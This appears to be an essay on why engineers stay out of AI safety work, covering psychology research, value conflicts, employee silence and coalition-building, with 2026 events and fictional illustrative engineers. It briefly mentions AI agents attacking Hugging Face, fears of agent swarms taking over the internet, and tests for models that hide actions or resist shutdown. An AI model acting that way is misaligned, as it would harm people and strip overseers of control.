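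Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough, and tested them on five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so politics did bias their reading, but numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook also found very little motivated reasoning on a range of contentious scientific issues, and better reasoners tended to hold more pro-science beliefs on them.

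These failures don't overturn the 2012 survey. Many other surveys have found that knowledgeable people on opposite political sides disagree more than less knowledgeable people do, including about vaccines and fracking. The reason is still in doubt. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) points out that people with different politics have usually heard different things, so they may be reasoning correctly from different starting beliefs.

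In an experiment by Tappin and colleagues, Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, seeing FALSE should halve the odds that a statement is true. Someone who started at 90% should drop to about 82%, and someone who started at 20% should drop to about 11%, so two people can update correctly and still disagree. More analytic people ended up closer to the estimates given by Bayes' rule, with little sign of extra political bias. But an argument about AI is far more complex than a one-word signal, so people might still reason about it less fairly.

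In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the name of national security. A programmer who remembers this may give little weight to any claim that software is too dangerous to share. Discussing whether a powerful AI model is like an encryption program would be more useful than telling her that she is biased, which would be rude and possibly wrong.

### Doubting a problem because of its solution

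Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. In one experiment, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of Republicans believed the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' answers didn't change, but liberals did something similar in an experiment on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

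The experiments had 120 to 188 participants each. If 120 people were split evenly by party and policy, only 30 Republicans would have read each version, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points.

Mirela, another fictional engineer, maintains an open-source program for running language models on a laptop. She reads an article arguing that AI could escape human control, and that anyone who publishes a powerful model should therefore need a licence. None of her volunteers could afford a lawyer. By the end, she has found four flaws in the argument about losing control. She might have found fewer if the article had instead called for public funding for free testing tools.

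Researchers could find out by randomly giving open-source developers one ending or the other and asking how dangerous they think AI is. But lower estimates after the licensing version wouldn't always be a sign of bias. If big AI companies wrote the article and the licence would keep out their competitors, Mirela would have a good reason to trust their warning less. The experiment would work better if the same independent scientist proposed both remedies. It should also include people who have wanted to regulate technology companies for years, who might accept a weak argument for AI risk because it supports regulation.

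### The fatalist in the cultural theory of risk

Cultural cognition grew out of a theory by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that disputes about risk are part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society". Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that their theory sorts ways of life by "group", which is how much people depend on a close community, and "grid", which is how far rank and fixed roles decide what they can do.

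| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Fatalist | Hierarchist |
| Low grid | Individualist | Egalitarian |

The theory predicts that individualists will dismiss environmental warnings because believing them would lead to restrictions on business. It predicts that egalitarians will readily believe the warnings because they already blame industry for inequality, and that hierarchists will resent any suggestion that the people in charge are incompetent.

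Fatalists live under other people's rules and have no group to resist them with. In *Assessing the Operationalization of Cultural Theory through Surveys*, Cambardella, Fath and colleagues (2020) write that fatalists see nature as random and retreat from climate change because any action seems fruitless. In a common survey for identifying fatalists, respondents say whether they agree that "cooperating with others rarely works" and that the future is too uncertain for serious plans.

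Joaquín, the founder who thinks nothing he does will change the odds of an AI disaster, would probably disagree with both statements, because he recruits people and makes plans for a living. He is fatalistic only about AI, whereas a fatalist in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense would expect the other members of any project to let him down.

The theory predicts attitudes to risk only modestly. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results from 15,660 people. Egalitarians saw more environmental risk (a correlation of 0.25), while hierarchists and individualists saw less (−0.18 and −0.17). The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 6% of the differences in how much risk people saw. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) had reported a similar figure of about 5% from earlier, mainly European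 studies.

Kahan blames the older questionnaires, on which one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. His own scales produced the much larger gap over climate change, but he was comparing people who differed on both scales at once. Sjöberg had warned that comparing people at the extremes can make a weak relationship look strong.

The correlation for fatalists was 0.03, effectively zero. They saw about as much danger as anyone else, so if they do less about it, a lack of concern is probably not the reason. But they are hard to study. Cambardella and colleagues note that surveys often leave fatalism out, and that the theory predicts fatalists will withdraw from public life.

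AI also doesn't fit the theory well. Egalitarians who distrust big business should readily believe that its products could kill everyone, but some of the AI industry's fiercest critics, such as Emily Bender and Natasha Lennard, reject that warning. Perhaps this is because AI executives have given it themselves, whereas oil executives did not widely warn the public that oil might end civilisation.

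### Five commitments

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known defender of open-source AI. He thinks that people will increasingly read everything through AI systems, so a handful of companies controlling those systems would have dangerous power over public opinion. Anyone can study and adapt a published model. LeCun also expects openness to make people safer. In the arguments that *Why They Disagree* extracts from his podcast interview, he predicts that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

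The strongest objection is that nobody can recall a published model. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers, but people who have downloaded a copy can strip out its safeguards and keep using it. LeCun's spam filter also works only where defence can keep up with attack. Defence might keep up with propaganda, but even one successful attack with an engineered virus could be too many. Mirela could fairly answer that secrecy doesn't guarantee safety, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed.

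The investor Marc Andreessen sees technical progress as a moral duty. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. A supporter of progress could accept this sum and still doubt that a year's delay would reduce the risk that much, and would be right if companies simply waited for the delay to end.

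Stephen Messer, co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], is just as enthusiastic about progress but denies the danger. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) expects "the most magical stretch of history" so far. He says that AI pessimists used to predict mass unemployment, and switched to predicting extinction in late 2023 when the jobs did not disappear. US unemployment has stayed between about 4.3% and 4.5%. But AI Impacts was already asking researchers about extremely bad outcomes in 2016, and a mistaken forecast about radiologists is weak evidence about whether people can control AI.

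The computer scientist Timnit Gebru gives priority to justice for people whom AI is already harming. In 2023 she and her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of AI come from the decisions of people and companies, and that regulators should protect those already suffering, including exploited workers. On this view, the industry has a duty to help a man whom the police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match, and the possibility that a larger number of people might die later doesn't excuse it from that duty.

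But if it is unjust to test a faulty system on people who never agreed to it, it is also unjust to expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death without their consent. Gebru would presumably reply that she doesn't believe the risk is real, which is a disagreement about facts rather than principle.

People who share this commitment don't always agree on those facts. *In the crosshairs of AI* (Smith, 2026) is an interview with two technology workers, Josh and Yasmine, for the socialist magazine Tempest. Yasmine finds it implausible that current AI development will lead to AGI, and thinks the term "AI" hides the harm the software does. Josh is undecided about AGI but already sees something like AI improving itself with human help. He also thinks it is wrong to dismiss language models as mere next-word predictors.

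In 2024 Michał Górny, a developer of the Linux-based operating system Gentoo, proposed that the project ban contributions made with AI tools, and its council agreed. His reasons included AI companies' disregard for copyright, their energy use, and the layoffs and spam that the tools were encouraging. Someone who thinks AI is built on theft may see alignment research as helping thieves improve their product. Most of that research also involves running models, which people who refuse to use AI at all won't do.

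Refusing to use AI is consistent with objecting to it, and it lets people avoid taking part in something they think is wrong. But if everyone with strong objections also refuses to examine AI, testing will be left to the people with the fewest objections. A refuser could answer that vegetarians don't have to inspect slaughterhouses. That is fair, although vegetarians do benefit from slaughterhouse inspections.

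Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, accepts AI as humanity's successor. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for more intelligent beings to take over and should not try to hold them back. He doesn't think greater minds should have to serve lesser ones. He sees such machines as humanity's offspring, and asks why we shouldn't expect them to outlive us and make their own decisions, as parents expect of their children.

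Parents also hope that their children will be decent people, and most don't expect their children to kill them. An AI could be far more intelligent than us and care about nothing we value, or feel nothing at all. Even people who welcome a successor therefore have a reason to work on alignment, because it could affect what kind of successor they get. Sutton also can't consent on behalf of 8 billion people who might not want to be replaced.

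### Criticism of the safety community's values

Some people stay out because they distrust the morals of the people already working on AI safety. Many people in the field have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, or to the rationalist community, which formed online around essays on clear thinking. Some are longtermists, who think protecting the far future is one of the most important things people can do today.

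In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They grouped longtermism, effective altruism and rationalism with four other movements, including transhumanism, and traced the group's ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and lead people to neglect those whom AI harms today.

The last point worries them because of longtermist arithmetic. If the future could hold 10 million billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. By that measure, no injustice happening today could matter as much, and someone who always acted on such calculations could excuse almost anything.

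But people don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. Andreessen's argument depends on the number of people alive today, and an engineer can fear for her daughter without a theory about the year 3000. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the idea that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism among the oversimplified stories that spread when the two sides avoid each other. The bundle also groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to ban it. A connection with eugenics, however ugly, doesn't show that a machine will obey its makers.

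The best argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* is that engineers test a product against its intended use, and nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for specific tasks instead. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with both the argument and the recommendation.

Also in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community's habits more than its philosophy. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had a large influence on policy for its size. They warned that its members could come to think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also criticises these ties for excluding people outside the group. An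 engineer who doesn't know the jargon may conclude that the field has no place for her, whatever she thinks of the danger.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that safety researchers share their work publicly and document it well enough for outsiders to check. This would help critics find mistakes, but it wouldn't change who gets hired or who feels welcome. An insular group can still be right, and in the AI Impacts surveys, many researchers with no special interest in the subject also saw some chance of catastrophe.

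AI safety researchers mostly work separately from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Some of this separation is normal, since specialists in any subject mostly work with each other.

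Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to classify more than 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they dealt with the other field. They found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the lack of engagement as a deliberate refusal, but their method can't show that, since someone writing about bias in mortgage decisions may have had no reason to mention rogue AI. Still, an engineer who reads only one field's papers will rarely come across a fair account of the other.

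### Which commitments block cooperation

Most of these commitments rule out particular policies or kinds of work and leave others open.

| Commitment | What it rules out | Does it block all cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Open source and decentralised power | Licences for publishing models, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow | No |
| Technical progress as a moral good | Bans and long pauses | No |
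| Justice for people harmed now | Policies that take money or attention from present harms | No |
| Refusal to use or legitimise AI | Testing models or making them easier to sell | No, since refusers can support a ban |
| AI as humanity's successor | Keeping humans in control permanently | Only if any successor will do |

People can stay out even when their commitments don't require it. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the labels used by a campaign against technology, but his case for progress doesn't rule out paying for alignment research. Mirela, who believes in open source, might turn down an invitation to test models because the organisers once supported licensing. She would be boycotting people she disagrees with, since testing a model wouldn't compromise her belief.

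LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both want humanity to survive, so better evidence could in principle lead them to agree. But it would not change the mind of someone who expects machines to replace us and would welcome any successor more intelligent than we are.

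## Why do worried people in AI stay silent and keep working?

Wen, the fictional engineer at a frontier AI company, believes the danger is real and has no objection to the safety community's values, but he keeps quiet in meetings and goes on preparing training runs. His silence and his continued work may have separate causes, since a person can speak out and keep the job, as several researchers did in September 2026, or resign without saying why.

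### Thinking that nobody else is worried

Wen might keep quiet because he thinks his colleagues are calm. If they are also worried and think the same about him, this is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Each of them takes the others' silence as a sign of confidence, even though he is worried and silent himself.

Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of Silence*, found that people concerned about climate change were more willing to discuss it when they knew that others shared their concern than when they underestimated how many did. In a second study, correcting this underestimate made concerned people more willing to talk. People who thought that others disagreed expected to come across as less competent, which helped explain their reluctance, but fear of being disliked did not. Both studies measured willingness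 to talk, not whether people later did.

Engineers' careers depend on looking competent, so the fear of looking foolish could easily silence them. The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes a hypothetical young researcher who skips her slides about extinction because the two confident speakers before her have made her afraid of embarrassing herself. One reader replied that they had found the arguments for doom fairly convincing and had no coherent answer to them, "but the conclusion just sounded silly".

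People across a whole country can misjudge what their fellow citizens think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans Experience a False Social Reality*, surveyed 6,119 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, depending on the policy, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Ignorance of the figures may explain part of this gap, since people who have no idea often guess about half, but it can't explain all of it because these guesses were below half.

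Colleagues who eat lunch together should know each other's views better than those of strangers in other states. People can also overestimate how common a view is, as the Canadians in Ross's survey did with climate fatalism. A company could find out whether its engineers misjudge how many of their colleagues are worried by asking them anonymously whether they are worried themselves and how many of their colleagues they think are.

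### Sixty worried engineers

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers are worried about losing control of AI. Each of the 60 thinks only 20 are worried, and would speak up only if they believed at least 40 others agreed. So nobody speaks, and the silence in meetings seems to confirm that only 20 are worried.

Then somebody runs an anonymous poll and announces the result to the whole company. Each worried engineer learns that 59 colleagues agree, well above the threshold of 40. All 60 are now willing to speak, although nobody has become more worried or learned anything new about AI.

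A petition with names would have been much less reliable. If the engineers trusted only the signatures they could see, 39 brave people could sign and the other 21 would still hold back, even though a fortieth signature would lead the remaining 20 to sign.

Making the announcement public also matters. Suppose each engineer wants 40 others to speak up with her, not just agree with her. From a private email with the figure, she would learn that 59 colleagues are worried, but not that they had received the same email, so she still couldn't count on them to speak up. After a public announcement, everyone knows the figure, knows that the others know it, and so on. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge.

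A count of worried engineers can also confirm to them that silence is safer, for example if each learns that only 34 others agree. And it would do little to help an engineer who is afraid of her manager.

### Knowing and not discussing

People sometimes stay silent about a problem that everyone around them already knows about. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–01 in a rural Norwegian town, which she calls Bygdaby in *Living in Denial* (2011). Snow came late, and the ski area had to open with artificial snow. Residents knew about climate change and told her that it worried them, but they rarely discussed it with each other or raised it in local politics.

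Norgaard calls this socially organised denial. People didn't reject the science, but they followed unspoken rules about what to pay attention to, what to talk about and which feelings to show, which kept a frightening subject out of daily life. Talking about the climate also made people feel guilty, since Norway had grown rich on oil. Residents would point out that Norway was a small country, or that the United States was much worse. An engineer at an AI company could similarly point out that her team is small, or that a competitor is more reckless.

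A study of one town can't show how common this is, and some residents may have kept quiet because they had nothing useful to say. But if Norgaard's explanation fits an AI company, announcing a poll result won't help much, because the engineers already know their colleagues are worried. Making the subject routine might help more, for example by ending every project review with half an hour on what could go badly wrong, so that nobody has to spoil the mood by bringing it up.

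### Shares, contracts and the law

Speaking up can also cost employees money. AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after a set time. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that employees have to stay for six before their shares vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

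Waiting can look especially sensible just before a company goes public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A frightened engineer could easily decide in September to wait until the next year to speak out.

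Having a fortune at stake may not stop people from worrying about AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and senior employees usually own the most shares. Marks was giving an insider's impression, and nobody has published a survey that would confirm it. Even if he is right, money may still affect what worried employees do about their concerns.

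Some employees have had to sign contracts that limited what they could say. In 2024 OpenAI was asking people who left to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. According to Tech Policy Press, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million over such an agreement. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. That June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", asking companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk. A year later, Senator Grassley's office said that severance and confidentiality agreements at some AI companies were still discouraging people from going to the government.

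Existing whistleblower laws offer limited help because they often protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff, provided they act in good faith. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. Until it passes, insiders have to rely on a patchwork of laws written mostly for other industries.

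California has its own law, but late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's AI-specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Wen, who prepares training runs, might not qualify.

Firings can frighten people whatever the law says. Even when a dismissal isn't retaliation, colleagues who don't know the reason for it may assume the worst and keep their own concerns to themselves. In October 2026, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent dismissals at OpenAI exposed the danger of leaving safety to the companies.

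### Making peace with the work

A worried engineer also has to justify her work to herself. The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement explains how people take part in things they would normally condemn. They keep their moral standards but persuade themselves that those standards don't apply in this case. Bandura described eight ways of doing this, and six of them are easy to imagine at an AI company.

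| Bandura's mechanism | What an engineer might say |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "We have to get there first, because we're the careful ones." |
| Euphemistic language | "It wasn't an attack, it was unexpected agent behaviour." |
| Flattering comparison | "Our competitors don't even test for this." |
| Displaced responsibility | "Management decides what we release." |
| Diffused responsibility | "I only work on the data." |
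| Minimised consequences | "We'd notice before anything serious happened." |

The other two are dehumanising the victims and blaming them. They fit badly here, because the people in danger include the engineer's own family.

Any of these statements could be true. If the engineer's company is more careful than its competitors, and a worse one would take its place at the front, she has a good reason to stay, even if she also finds it comforting. One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to ask what would change her mind. If she stays because her company is careful, she should be able to describe the carelessness that would make her leave. If she treats every new incident as another reason to stay, she is probably making excuses.

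### A public count in July 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the nearest thing so far to a public count of worried people in the industry. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so it asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing everyone down together.

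John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The same reasoning applies in the example of the 60 engineers. A Google researcher who suspected that people at OpenAI wanted a way to slow down could now see their names on the statement, and they could see hers. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

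If pluralistic ignorance had been holding many people back, the published list should have encouraged others to sign. The list grew only modestly, passing 1,200 names by the end of July and 1,300 by early September. Perhaps most of the people who were willing to sign had done so at the start.

The list also doesn't show that the signatories had to overcome much fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief research officer both signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So the episode fits the simpler explanation that people speak when it is safe. A petition also counts only its supporters, so it can't show what share of all employees agree, as an anonymous poll would.

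The signatories did not promise to slow down, refuse particular projects, or resign if the government did nothing. They also did not endorse a specific law or give a probability of catastrophe. Some went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive.

Someone who asks the government to act while continuing to work on AI may be displacing responsibility, but a sensible person would do the same if she believed her company couldn't slow the race alone. Signing an appeal for government action is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, one would have to see what she does when slowing down becomes possible and requires her to give something up.

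### A resignation and its effects

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on 8 September. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes a man who wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no other company would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers admit to more fear in private than in public.

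If Coxon is right about Anthropic, pluralistic ignorance explains little there, because the employees already know about each other's fears. Moral justification fits better, and so does the possibility that they are right. His account of OpenAI leaves more room for employees misjudging their colleagues, or not having thought much about the danger. But he is one witness, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

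Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon the next day that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Nolan compares his estimate with the 10% median for loss of control in an AI Impacts survey, but Hubinger's is considerably more alarming because the survey question had no ten-year limit and also covered disempowerment.

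The alignment researcher Paul Christiano soon joined in, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimony from current and former employees. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* described one video in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The employees also said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, an incentive that would not appear in a contract or vesting schedule.

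Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators monitor safety inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This commitment was more specific than anything in the July statement.

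But it did not stop the race. Both companies released new models in September, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one. Less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

Three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Bernie Sanders quoted the fears of "the very people building this technology" when he promised legislation to pause AI development (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

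A less flattering explanation for the sudden alarm is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it (Fortune, 2026). Unlike breaking pluralistic ignorance, which reveals what people already believed, a cascade gives them a new belief. The AI Impacts surveys show that many AI researchers were already worried, but many of the 100 million people who saw Coxon's post may have been hearing the argument for the first time. Asking the same people again in a year would show how much of the alarm lasts.

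### Is staying a way of helping?

Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger and still works at Anthropic. His choice is easy to defend, because alignment researchers need access to the most capable models, and much of the evidence about how those models misbehave comes from inside the companies. If everyone who was worried resigned, people who weren't worried would make all the decisions. Insiders can also warn the public with an authority that outsiders lack, as Hubinger and Marks did while keeping their jobs.

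The defence is strongest for people whose work makes systems safer, and weaker for someone like Coxon, who trained models to be more capable, or like Wen. They would have to show that their influence on colleagues does more good than their daily work does harm, which is hard to show for an engineer who never mentions his fears in a meeting.

An employee's influence over a company can also shrink. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the company was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to shape. Someone who joined a company to influence its direction may stay for years after losing the ability to do so, especially if their shares are still vesting.

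Critics also reject the idea that companies have no choice. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he said. Coxon called the plan to win the race and solve alignment on the way a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". On this view, a careful employee makes the gamble look more respectable than it is. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation because Hubinger admitted the danger while still helping to run the company.

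Newport's reaction is understandable, but it could encourage silence. If employees who admit their fears get more abuse than colleagues who say nothing, fewer will admit them. The public would then know less about the danger, and the companies would carry on as before.

Neither side has good evidence about how much insiders achieve. Some insiders' successes leave no trace, such as persuading a company to quietly drop a dangerous feature, and a company would rarely publicise the warnings it ignored. The outside evaluators could help by recording which safety objections employees raise and what managers do about them. Well before his next shares vest, Wen could write down what would make him resign and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

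## Can people who disagree about AI risk form a coalition around alignment?

Members of a coalition can have different reasons for wanting the same thing done. Hanneke, the fictional compiler engineer who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, and Wen, who is frightened by his own work at a frontier AI company, could both sign a letter asking for independent tests of powerful models, even though she would expect the testers to find little and he would expect them to find something alarming.

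### Agreeing on an action without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where people worried about present harms and people worried about the long term often work separately. They recommend such agreements when people share an urgent practical problem but are unlikely to settle their deeper disagreement soon. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters disagreed about where rights come from.

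The first condition clearly holds for AI risk, since even experts who discussed it for months barely moved closer to agreement. The second, urgency, is harder to establish. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume AI policy is urgent, and Hanneke might reply that she has plenty of time to settle the disagreement first.

They also cite historical cases. In 2003 two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, argued publicly about what the technology could do, and the press reduced the field to a caricature of their dispute. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. A few selected cases can't show that unity explains the different outcomes, and both superpowers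 had their own reasons to want the treaty.

Incompletely theorised agreements can break down suddenly because nobody has stated their limits. Hanneke might support testing until the day a regulator uses a test result to block a model she considers harmless. Such agreements can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, according to Stix and Maas, is an agreement as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement. They advise agreeing on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

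People with very different views on AI risk have already worked together to describe the evidence. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that humans could lose control of AI. They also included Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey. But the report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies, so its advisers didn't have to agree on what policies to demand.

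### How broad should "AI safety" be?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broader view of AI safety because tying the field to existential risk can shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that much of the work resembles ordinary safety engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the few papers directly about existential risk.

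An engineer like Dorota, who maintains hospital databases and distrusts talk of extinction, might feel she belongs in a field described this broadly. But the review's method made a broad result likely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" appears in much research on ordinary reliability. They stopped searching in November 2023 and left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the work on loss of control first appears. Their review shows that AI safety can include many kinds of research, but not how a coalition should divide its effort among them.

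The main objection to a broad agenda is that it could dilute work on existential risk. A foundation could set aside £10 million for "AI safety", spend all of it on helping software read blurry X-rays, and fund nothing on models that resist being shut down. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish work on existential risk, but funders could still move money away from it.

A broad definition of AI safety can attract support while hiding disagreement. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 68% of respondents said that AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The questionnaire defined safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. Hardly anyone would object to those goals, and according to the paper, different definitions in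 the two surveys may explain part of the increase.

A coalition can keep concern about loss of control from being diluted by including it explicitly in its demands. For example, it could ask that outside testers check both whether a model discriminates and whether it hides its actions or resists shutdown. People who fight for present victims of AI would get the first test and Wen would get the second, and neither side would have to accept the other's view of what matters most.

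### A demand for each reason

The table pairs each reason for disengagement with an approach a campaigner might try. Most of these pairings are inferences from research on other subjects, and nobody has tested them together on engineers.

| Reason for staying out | Demand they could support | Message likely to repel them | Suitable messenger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks catastrophe very unlikely | Outside testing with published results | "We are all going to die" | A sceptic who tests models | Weak |
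| Has hardly thought about it | Research funding | Unexplained jargon | A colleague in the same field | Moderate: interviews changed beliefs more than behaviour |
| Thinks nothing will help | One task with a visible result | More detail about the disaster | Someone who has changed a policy | Moderate for health, weak for AI |
| Thinks rivals will build it anyway | Incident reporting shared between countries | A pause by one country | An arms-control inspector | Weak |
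| Puts another crisis first | Incident reporting that covers present harms | "Your cause is a distraction" | Someone from that cause | Weak |
| Distrusts hype | Outside testing | A chief executive's warning | An academic with no company funding | Moderate: polls on trust, but of the general public |
| Defends open source | Whistleblower protection | Licences for publishing models | An open-source maintainer | Moderate: small experiments on other issues |
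| Sees progress as a duty | Research funding | A long pause | A scientist who relies on AI | Weak |
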